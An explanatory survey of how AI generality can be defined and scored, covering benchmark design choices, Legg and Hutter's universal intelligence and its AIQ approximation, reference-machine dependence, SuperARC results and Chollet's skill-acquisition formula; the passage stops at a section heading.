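# Definitions of AI generality and how each can be scored

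## What a generality score has to specify

An AI system's generality is how many different kinds of task it can handle. A chatbot that drafts letters, explains tax forms and repairs spreadsheets is more general than a spam filter, which handles only one kind of task. This is the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces that term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and notes that Shane Legg coined it again in 2001, unaware of Gubrud's use. Researchers still disagree about what "general" means, and so about how to measure it.

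The disagreement becomes a practical problem when someone needs to score generality, for example to test whether more general AI systems are harder to control. Controllability here means how reliably people can direct, correct, restrict or stop a system. Two papers give reasons to suspect a link. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues that generality makes systems harder to audit and secure. It criticises the European Union's AI Act for restricting some specialised models more than general ones. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) warns that general-purpose agents may carry risks from one sector into another and behave unexpectedly in settings nobody planned for. Neither paper measures how controllability changes with generality.

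To measure how generality relates to controllability, a researcher would give each of a range of systems a generality score and a controllability score (from tests of, say, whether it stops when told to), then compute the correlation between the two. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the systems lie on a rising straight line, so that each extra point of generality comes with a fixed gain in controllability, and −1 when the line falls. A correlation near 0 means there is no straight-line trend. If the generality scores actually measure something else, the correlation won't show how generality relates to controllability.

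### Generality, capability and autonomy

Capability is the property most likely to be scored as generality by mistake. Stockfish, a chess engine, plays better than any human but does nothing else, so it is extremely capable and hardly general at all. An office assistant program that writes, translates, calculates and schedules about as well as an average clerk would be far more general than Stockfish, even though it wouldn't excel at any single task.

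Language models are hard to classify as general or not because they do some tasks well and others badly. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) judged that, as of September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals wrote short essays and simple code as well as a competent adult, but did little better than an unskilled person at most other tasks, including mathematics. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that language models should count as general because they already covered so many topics, languages and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth must be measured against some standard of performance, so mathematics does not yet count toward a model's breadth if the model often gets it wrong.

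Their own definition of generality is therefore the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. This is sensible, but it ties breadth to overall ability again. If a developer improves a model evenly across all tasks, the model reaches the target on more of them and its generality score rises, even though it attempts the same tasks as before. Separating breadth from ability takes a further formal step.

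Autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction, is a different property again. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four systems from 0 to 5 on both scales:

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 |

The car is the most autonomous of the four systems but less general than either language model. Treating the grades as numbers gives a correlation of about −0.43 between autonomy and generality. This figure comes from four hand-picked systems graded by judgement, so it is not a reliable estimate for AI at large, but the grades do show that one scale cannot replace the other. Autonomy also depends on designers' choices. Morris and colleagues write that higher levels of autonomy are "unlocked, but not determined" by progress in capability. For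 example, a company can run the same model as a summarising tool or let it act unattended for hours.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that developers can raise a system's autonomy only by making outside oversight less frequent or weaker. OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A generality score based on that wording would already include some loss of control, so a negative correlation between the score and controllability would partly result from the definition.

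### The five choices

Anyone scoring generality has to decide which tasks to include, how much weight to give each one, what counts as success on a single task, how to combine the results, and what resources and prior knowledge the system may use. If a published definition leaves any of these open, whoever runs the test has to decide.

The task set, or list of tasks to test, is the most obvious thing to specify and perhaps the hardest. Morris and colleagues think nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, so they propose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that testers keep adding to. They don't require physical tasks for AGI, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among his five proposed tests, along with understanding a film and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines.

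Even with the activities fixed, the count depends on how finely one divides them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be labelled "social media", "translation", or just predicting the next fragment of text. A wider label makes the model look more general, but under the widest label, simple utilities such as encryption routines would look even more general.

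Task weights decide how much each task contributes to the total. Counting every task equally is also a weighting, one that gives chess as much weight as medical diagnosis. Another option is to weight uses by what they earn. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, a leaked document showed OpenAI and Microsoft in effect doing this privately, by treating a system as "general" once it generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. But by this standard, BlackRock's investment software Aladdin, which managed $21.6 trillion of assets in 2020, should rank as much more general than a language model, and Google's advertising algorithms probably should too.

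Most researchers judge a system's success on a task by comparing it with people. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. The system's percentile is the percentage of that group it outperforms. A threshold is the level at which the task counts as done, such as the 50th percentile.

A system's score depends heavily on the group of people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most people in that sample cannot program, so a model that writes clumsy but working code would rank at a high percentile there, while the same code would rank at a low one among programmers. Language models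 also give different answers on different runs, so a tester has to decide whether one success in ten attempts counts as a success.

A different rule for combining results can completely change how the systems rank. The percentiles below are invented for illustration, and "recall" means remembering a conversation a week later.

| | Chess | Essays | Programming | Translation | Recall | Mean | Lowest | Tasks at 50th or above | Tasks at 90th or above |
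|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre assistant | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| Uneven language model | 30 | 95 | 98 | 97 | 5 | 65 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The uneven model has the highest mean, while the assistant has the highest minimum score and the most tasks at or above the median. If the threshold is raised to the 90th percentile, the assistant drops to last place, behind a program that only plays chess. Changing the weights can also change the ranking. If recall counts for half the total and the other four tasks share the rest, the uneven model's mean falls from 65 to 42.5, below the assistant's.

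Published definitions use versions of each of these rules. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes an agent's worst result across the test batteries in each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory, and requires a minimum in every family. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reports that Marcus requires success on at least three of his five tasks. Morris and colleagues require a given level on "most" tasks and do not specify the share, though they expect it to be very high but below 100%. Burnell and colleagues prefer to keep a whole profile across ten mental faculties, but they treat a score below the human median on even one of them as a significant weakness, so in practice the lowest score matters a great deal.

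Finally, a generality score has to specify what software and tools the system may use during the test. A model usually takes a test through a harness, the surrounding software that supplies its instructions, gives it tools such as a web browser and manages its memory. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and users never use the model without them. They acknowledge that crediting the system for its tools is rather like concluding that a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a test of historical knowledge allows web search, it measures searching. At a minimum, they would give the people in the human baseline the same tools.

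Testers can at least hold the harness constant across systems. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs AI agents through one harness on nine benchmarks, partly because agents otherwise differ so much in their surrounding software and running costs. Prior knowledge is harder to hold constant. If the test questions were in a model's training data, the model may be reproducing memorized answers, which is why Burnell and colleagues want private test sets.

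### One claim, several verdicts

Sometimes these choices alone determine whether a system counts as general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what each counts as an achievement, and adds a sixth position whose holders reject any single definition. It then applies them all to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

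| Family of definitions | What counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Output on a chosen set of tasks | AGI, if one accepts the tasks as broad enough |
| Economic | Paid work the system could take over | Undecided without evidence of broad labour substitution |
| Levels of AGI | Place in a grid of performance and generality | "Emerging", below competent AGI |
| Psychometric | Matching an educated adult across ten ability domains | Not AGI; long-term memory is a critical weakness |
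| Skill acquisition | Efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks | Not AGI; the best 2025 contest entry scored 24% on puzzles people find easy |
| Deflationary | No agreed unit | No yes-or-no answer |

The performance and psychometric rows can use the same human baseline, the well-educated adult, but they differ in the task set and the rule for combining results. A performance definition requires a system to beat that adult on a selection of tasks, while the psychometric one requires it to match the adult in every ability. The systems tested under the psychometric definition scored very high in some abilities and very low in others.

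Someone who accepts the claim can object that the stricter definitions set the bar in the wrong place, because failing at novelty puzzles shouldn't matter if a system does most of what an educated adult is paid to do. Aguilera Briones grants the objection some force, but treats it as an argument for adopting one definition over another, which its proponents should make openly. That seems right, since more test results would not settle which definition to adopt.

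The comparison has limits. Aguilera Briones reconstructed the claim from a recurring line of argument, chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone. The "same systems" are only loosely the same, because the "Emerging" label applies to the chatbots of September 2023 and the 24% to entries in a puzzle competition. Newer systems may well get different results, but the contrast between beating an adult at some things and matching one at everything does not depend on the date.

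### Four ways of making generality exact

Four approaches specify the five choices most fully. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define universal intelligence as a system's expected success across all computable environments (those a computer program could in principle generate), with simpler ones counting for more. François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains skill at unfamiliar tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience, and tests it with the ARC-AGI puzzles. The Levels of AGI framework places systems on a grid of performance and generality, and similar later work, including that of Burnell and colleagues, scores systems against people on each ability. The fourth approach lists tasks and counts how many the system can do.

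## Universal intelligence as success across all computable environments

Any list of tasks that people write will probably favour what people are good at. To avoid writing one, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed dozens of informal definitions into a single sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They took "a wide range" to mean every environment a computer could simulate, so nobody has to pick tasks or set a human baseline. The definition also needs no threshold, because partial success earns partial credit.

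### From agent to formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With fair coins, the agent should always guess one head, which is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

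Legg and Hutter set goals with rewards because they can't assume that the agent understands language. A dog trainer does the same by giving treats for the right behaviour. Changing what earns the reward changes the goal, so almost any game, exam or puzzle can be presented this way.

Formally, the agent $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment $\mu$ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The definition ignores how the agent works inside, so Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic look-up table of prepared answers would count as intelligent if it did well enough.

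The next ingredient is a measure of success in one environment. Simply adding up rewards doesn't work, because an endless stream of them can add up to infinity. Timing matters too. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per step from the start, while another averages 0.2 for 80 steps as it explores and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps it trails by 900 to 936. The usual remedy is discounting, which makes each later reward count a little less than the one before. But if each step keeps 95% of the previous step's weight, the agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and any other rate would be just as arbitrary. So Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value $V$ of an agent in an environment is then its expected total reward:

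$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

The task set contains every such environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. These environments can involve chance, since a program can specify the probabilities of a fair coin. There are infinitely many of them, so they can't all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight.

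To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. For a trillion random coin flips there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself. $K(\mu)$ is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that specifies the environment $\mu$. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, which gives the full measure:

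$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all the admitted environments, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A polynomial can also produce those four numbers followed by 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. An agent that expects simple patterns does well on average under Legg and Hutter's weights, though it will sometimes fail.

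### A small example

Suppose only three environments existed, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Real chess would need a far longer program. The values in the last three columns are invented.

| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Coin guesser | Chess specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Maze | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
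| **Score** | | | **0.125** | **0.001** | **0.063** |

Chess weighs 1/128 as much as the coin game, so playing it perfectly adds almost nothing to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter likewise argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that only played chess, would score very low. They argue that a very basic learner, which only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, would outscore it by exploiting easy regularities in a huge number of environments.

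The coin guesser is a more awkward case because it handles only one environment out of three, yet gets twice the score of the agent that copes moderately with all of them. $\Upsilon$ is a weighted total of performance, so breadth raises it only by adding to that total. With infinitely many environments in the sum, it is harder to score well with one narrow skill, and Legg and Hutter point out that a very high score requires doing well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. But a middling score could come from either breadth or skill in a few heavily weighted environments.

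AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score by construction. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by $2^{-K}$, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It is unknown where humans would rank. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not do especially well against some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

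### Estimating a number that nobody can compute

$\Upsilon$ cannot be computed, even with unlimited time, because it depends on $K$, which is also uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for a given output requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which ones (the halting problem). A program that has printed nothing after a year might still print the right output later. Finding a program that produces the output therefore proves only that $K$ is no larger than that program's length.

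Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, got around this by sampling. If a computer writes programs by flipping coins, a particular program of $n$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$. Short programs turn up more often, in just the proportion that the weighting calls for, so nobody has to work out $K$ at all. The tester runs the agent in each sampled environment and takes a plain average of the rewards:

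$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}_{p_i}^{\pi}$$

$N$ is the number of sampled programs and $\hat{V}_{p_i}^{\pi}$ is the reward the agent collected with program $p_i$. Legg and Veness call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Legg and Veness used BF as their reference machine. It is a programming language with only eight symbols, which makes random programs easy to generate. On each turn, the agent's recent actions go onto an input tape and the program runs. The first number it writes becomes the reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and the next becomes the observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They ran each program twice, once with the sign of its rewards flipped, so an agent acting at random has an expected score of exactly zero.

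AIQ dealt with the halting problem by discarding any program that used more than 1,000 computing steps in a single turn. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit. The original measure has no such limit, so it includes environments with short but slow programs that AIQ leaves out. AIQ also drops the cap on total reward and uses episodes of fixed length without discounting. When several programs produce the same environment, all of them count towards its weight in AIQ, while $K$ depends only on the shortest.

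Legg and Veness tested six agents, using 10,000 sampled programs for each except MC-AIXI, which was too expensive to run that often. In episodes of 100,000 steps the ranking from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which picks actions at random.
2. Freq, which mostly repeats the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a standard learning algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each situation.
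4. Q(λ), a version that also credits earlier actions for a later reward.
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter episodes, every learning agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking while the others stayed in the same order. MC-AIXI seems to learn slowly because its model of the world is complex, and the first attempts to fix this failed. So whether it counts as more intelligent than HLQ(λ) depends on the episode length, which the tester has to choose.

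The results are encouraging but narrow. The only check on the scores is that they agree with the experimenters' expectations, and every agent except Random is an algorithm built to maximise reward. People have taken a related test, which Insa-Cabrera and colleagues built from small random worlds of three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness report that people did no better on it than simple Q-learning, and suspect that the worlds had too little structure for human abilities to help.

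### Dependence on the reference machine

Program length depends on the language, so the choice of reference machine determines the task weights. Suppose a second reference machine has chess built in, so that chess takes 3 bits and the coin game takes 10. In the table above, the chess specialist's score rises to 0.125 and the coin guesser's falls to 0.001, though neither agent has changed. In a more realistic case from Legg and Veness, a reference machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules.

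The choice of machine hardly matters for complexity itself. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string. But the measure uses $2^{-K}$, so a difference of 10 bits in $K$ changes the weight by a factor of 1,024. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, adds that the guarantee is of little use for very small values of $K$, which carry most of the weight. He calls the formula a "metadefinition" because a suitable reference machine can turn it into virtually any performance measure.

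Bill Hibbard highlighted the problem in 2009, and Hutter himself later helped to prove how bad it can get. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, work with a slightly wider class of environments and with discounted rewards. A policy is an agent's rule for acting. A universal mixture, written $\xi$, is a weighted blend of all the environments in which each has some positive weight. Each reference machine produces one. An agent's score is its expected value in the mixture, and AIXI is whichever policy is optimal there. Their main results are:

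- **Theorem 6.** If rewards after some step $m$ count for nothing, there is a universal mixture under which every policy is optimal.
- **Theorem 7.** Take any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$. There is a universal mixture $\xi'$ such that, after any history consistent with $\pi$ where the expected value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the action $\pi$ takes is the only optimal one under $\xi'$.
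- **Theorem 11.** Under any given mixture, the scores of computable policies are dense in the set of all policies' scores, so some computable policy comes as close as desired to any score that a policy can achieve.
- **Corollary 13.** For any $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\xi'$ such that AIXI built on $\xi'$ scores less than $\varepsilon$ above the lowest possible score under $\xi$.
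- **Corollary 14.** For any policy that is optimal under $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\xi'$ under which that policy scores at most $\varepsilon$ while the best possible score is at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
- **Corollary 15.** For any computable policy and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\xi'$ under which that policy scores less than $\varepsilon$ below the maximum.
- **Theorem 18.** Every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all these environments. That is, no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one.

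The proof of Theorem 7 uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows $\pi$ but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. If that environment has enough weight, AIXI never deviates, so it never learns whether deviating would really end its rewards. By Corollary 15, even a policy of doing nothing can score as almost the most intelligent.

One rigged environment is enough to prove Corollary 14. In it, AIXI's usual first move leads to zero reward forever, and any other first move leads to the maximum reward. Giving this environment 99.9% of the weight leaves 0.1% for all the others, which is equivalent to making every other program only about 10 bits longer.

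The defence is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind Theorems 6 and 7 unnatural. The one for Theorem 6 has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and it stops working if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. Legg and Hutter had suggested limiting the reference machine to very simple designs, and expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But there is still no accepted test of what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines emulate each other, but found that the average he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine would still leave the standard machine to be chosen.

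The experimental evidence is limited but favourable. Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the BF tape, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the computing limit, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. They also point out that BF was the first machine they tried. But these changes are all small variations on one language, so the results support only the undisputed claim that similar machines give similar scores.

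The theorems rule out a universal intelligence score that holds regardless of the reference machine. They don't show that using two ordinary programming languages as reference machines would produce conflicting scores for ordinary agents. A score can therefore still be useful if its reference machine is named, just as a benchmark score is useful when its tasks are known.

### The case against favouring simple environments

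Agreeing on a reference machine would not settle whether simple environments should count for more. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They argue that simple and complex things coexist, such as organic molecules and the mammals they make up. They also find the word "simplicity" too vague to base a definition on.

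Kolmogorov complexity defines "simple" exactly, but only relative to a reference machine, so the choice of machine brings the vagueness back. The mathematics partly justifies Legg and Hutter's decision to give simpler environments more weight. Weights over infinitely many environments can have a finite total only if nearly all of them are tiny. Since only finitely many environments fall below any given level of complexity, the very complex ones must each get little weight under any such scheme. But the weight does not have to halve with each added bit of complexity, as it does in Legg and Hutter's measure.

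Hernández-Orallo objects that a test would normally give hard questions at least as much credit as easy ones, while this formula gives each hard one less. How far easy environments dominate depends on their number as well as their individual weight. The $N(h)$ environments of complexity $h$ have a total weight of $N(h) \times 2^{-h}$, and how steeply that total falls as $h$ increases depends on how the reference machine encodes programs. In AIQ it fell fairly slowly. Almost 40% of the usable BF programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more, and by about 30 symbols Legg and Veness often couldn't work out what a program did.

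A complex environment is not always a difficult one. Legg and Hutter describe a complex world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing performs perfectly. They still weight environments by complexity, because Occam's razor applies to theories of how the world works, not to how hard it is to earn rewards in it. François Chollet's definition of intelligence also uses algorithmic complexity, but to measure how far a task goes beyond what a system has already learned.

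Hernández-Orallo would measure difficulty by the complexity of the simplest policy that does acceptably well. He would average an agent's results at each level of difficulty and then combine the levels, perhaps with equal weight. His model is the C-test, an older test in which people continue sequences of letters such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Its score is

$$I(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} h^{e} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Hit}(\pi, x_{i,h})$$

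where Hit is 1 for a correct continuation and 0 otherwise, $x_{i,h}$ is the $i$-th of $N$ sequences at difficulty $h$, and the exponent $e$ sets how much extra credit harder levels earn. With $e = 0$ all levels count equally. If the three environments in the earlier table were three such levels, the all-rounder would average 0.4 and come first, while the two specialists would tie at 0.33. For someone who wants to measure breadth, that is a more sensible result than the one Legg and Hutter's weights give, though the tester again has to choose the weights.

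### Rewards and language models

The definition can apply to a language model, even though a language model doesn't obviously act to maximise reward. Developers often use rewards in training, but a finished chatbot receives none when it drafts a letter. The definition requires only a rule for choosing actions. A tester could turn the model into such a rule by adding a harness that puts the history of observations, rewards and actions into the prompt and reads the next action from the reply.

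Interpreting the score would be harder. Legg and Hutter note that reward-based tests of animals mix up two abilities, solving the task and working out what the task is. A language model with a low AIQ might have missed the pattern, or it might have ignored the numbers labelled as rewards. Telling it to maximise them would help, but then the score would depend partly on the wording of the prompt. In response to general doubts about goals, Legg and Hutter argue that an intelligence with no objective would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. A chatbot does take on objectives, but it usually gets them from a user's instructions, a channel Legg and Hutter left out because most agents couldn't use it.

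The amount of computation is another obstacle. A full AIQ test, with 10,000 programs and episodes of 100,000 steps, requires a billion decisions. That is manageable for Q-learning but impractical for a large language model, and no AIQ score for one appears to have been published.

Language models do have scores on a test that shares some of the same mathematics. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, gave models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that reproduces each. The reasoning is that a formula simpler than the sequence shows that the model has found its pattern. They sorted the correct answers into three groups. Some were real formulas, some merely listed the positions of the ones, and some simply printed the sequence back. The score is

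$$\varphi = \delta_1 \rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2 \rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3 \rho_3}{100}$$

where $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ are the shares of all answers that fall into the three groups, in that order. Each $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the answers become simpler relative to the sequences.

| Model | Real formulas | Lists of positions | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
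| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

AIXI and the method that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use to estimate complexity share the top of the published ranking, each with a perfect 1.000. Neither result is an ordinary test score, because the researchers' own method scores 1.000 by design and AIXI cannot run on any computer.

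Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have become worse at basic algorithmic reasoning. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), which announced an earlier version of the work, quotes Gary Marcus as saying that it fits his view that language models are not moving towards real intelligence. The scores only weakly support either claim. ChatGPT-5.2 could surely copy out a short string of digits, which would have been enough to score above zero. Getting all 100 wrong suggests that it tried to write real formulas and failed, or that there was a problem with the prompts or the grading. When the testers added sequences of ordinary whole numbers, the models scored much higher. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorised sequences and left those results out of the main ranking. They may be right, but the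 choice of sequences then largely determines how capable the models look.

SuperARC is also much further from Legg and Hutter's measure than AIQ is. Its sequence test has no rewards and no environment that reacts to the model, and every sequence counts equally whatever its complexity. It covers one kind of task, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of generality. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at it and still lack common sense.

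The systems that have scores on each of these tests are:

| Measure | What it keeps of the original | Systems with a score |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Everything | None by measurement; AIXI has the maximum by definition |
| AIQ | Interaction, rewards, more weight for short programs | Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), MC-AIXI |
| Insa-Cabrera and colleagues' small worlds | Interaction and rewards | People and Q-learning |
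| C-test | Complexity, as a measure of difficulty | People |
| SuperARC sequence test | Complexity, as a measure of how simple the answers are | 28 language models, 15 of them at 0.000 |

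## Intelligence as the efficiency of learning new skills

Legg and Hutter's measure does not account for how an agent acquired its skill, so a gigantic table of prepared answers can score as well as an agent that works each answer out. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, treats this as the main fault in how researchers test AI. He argues that a developer can reach any level of skill at a known task by writing human knowledge of the task into the program or by training the system on more examples. The system may still be no better than before at coping with anything new.

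Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill at unfamiliar tasks a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. He argues that skill at a task does not by itself demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range. Skill and intelligence are easy to confuse because they go together in humans. Someone who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that would also help them learn many other subjects, whereas a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers.

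### The formula

Chollet separates the learner from what it learns. For each task, the learner produces a "skill program", a frozen version of what it has learned about that task. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play video games is a learner, and the trained network for one game is a skill program. During training, the learner is given a series of situations, responds to them and gets feedback. During evaluation, the final skill program responds to new situations without further help from the learner.

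With the notation slightly simplified, the learner's intelligence is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks. Each task $T$ has a threshold $\theta_T$ and a weight $\omega_T$, which is the value the tester places on reaching that threshold. Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for all possible agents, but Chollet thinks a score makes sense only for a stated range of tasks, and that the tasks people care about are the only range anyone can currently assess.

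$C$ is a curriculum, meaning one possible sequence of training situations, responses and feedback, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that get the learner to the threshold, so a learner that reaches it half the time gets about half the credit.

The three terms in the fraction all use Kolmogorov complexity, $K$. The conditional version, $K(x \mid y)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when it has $y$ to work from. Let $S$ be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold, and $R$ the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training situations. $L_0$ is the learner before training, $L_t$ is the learner at step $t$, and $d_t$ is the data it receives at that step. Then

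$$GD = \frac{K(S \mid R, L_0)}{K(S)} \qquad P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid L_0)}{K(S)}$$

$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)} \sum_t \left[K(S \mid L_t) - K(S \mid L_t, d_t)\right]$$

$GD$ is the generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that the learner's starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training examples don't supply. Suppose the training examples label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule is that only positive numbers are true. This rule fails if the evaluation includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Legg and Hutter's weights reward expecting simple patterns, but in Chollet's formula a task on which the simplest rule keeps working has a generalization difficulty of zero and adds nothing to the score.

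$P$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the learner contained before training. Irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to $P$, so a chess learner is hardly penalized for also knowing French. $E$ stands for experience, the total relevant new information across all training steps. Repeated information adds nothing to $E$ once the learner has absorbed it. Until then, it still counts as new, so a slow learner accumulates more experience in reaching the same skill.

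### Lookup tables and fast learners

The figures below are invented. They cover a single task that every system is certain to master, with $\omega$ and $\theta$ both set to 1.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with every answer built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast learner that knows little | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slow learner that knows little | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
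| Fast learner that knows a lot | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The lookup table performs perfectly but scores zero, because it had the whole solution from the start and didn't need to generalize. A table that only records the answers from its training also scores zero, because it has no entry for a new situation and never reaches the threshold. If the training covered every possible situation, the table would pass the evaluation but still score zero, because the generalization difficulty would be zero.

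The fast learner that knows little scores highest, although it couldn't do the task at all before training. The score is therefore a poor guide to what a system can do today. The well-informed learner scores a third as high because the task was less new to it. It may learn just as quickly, but the formula alone can't show whether it does. This is one reason Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

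The formula includes breadth by averaging over all tasks in the scope, counting each task the system fails to learn as zero. In a scope of ten equally weighted tasks, a system that learns five with a score of 0.6 each averages 0.3, the same as a system that learns all ten with a score of 0.3 each. The formula therefore mixes breadth with performance, as universal intelligence does. Chollet has a separate term for breadth, a system's own scope, which is the set of valued tasks on which it can learn to reach the threshold. The size of that set comes closer to generality than his intelligence score does.

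### Why nobody computes the formula

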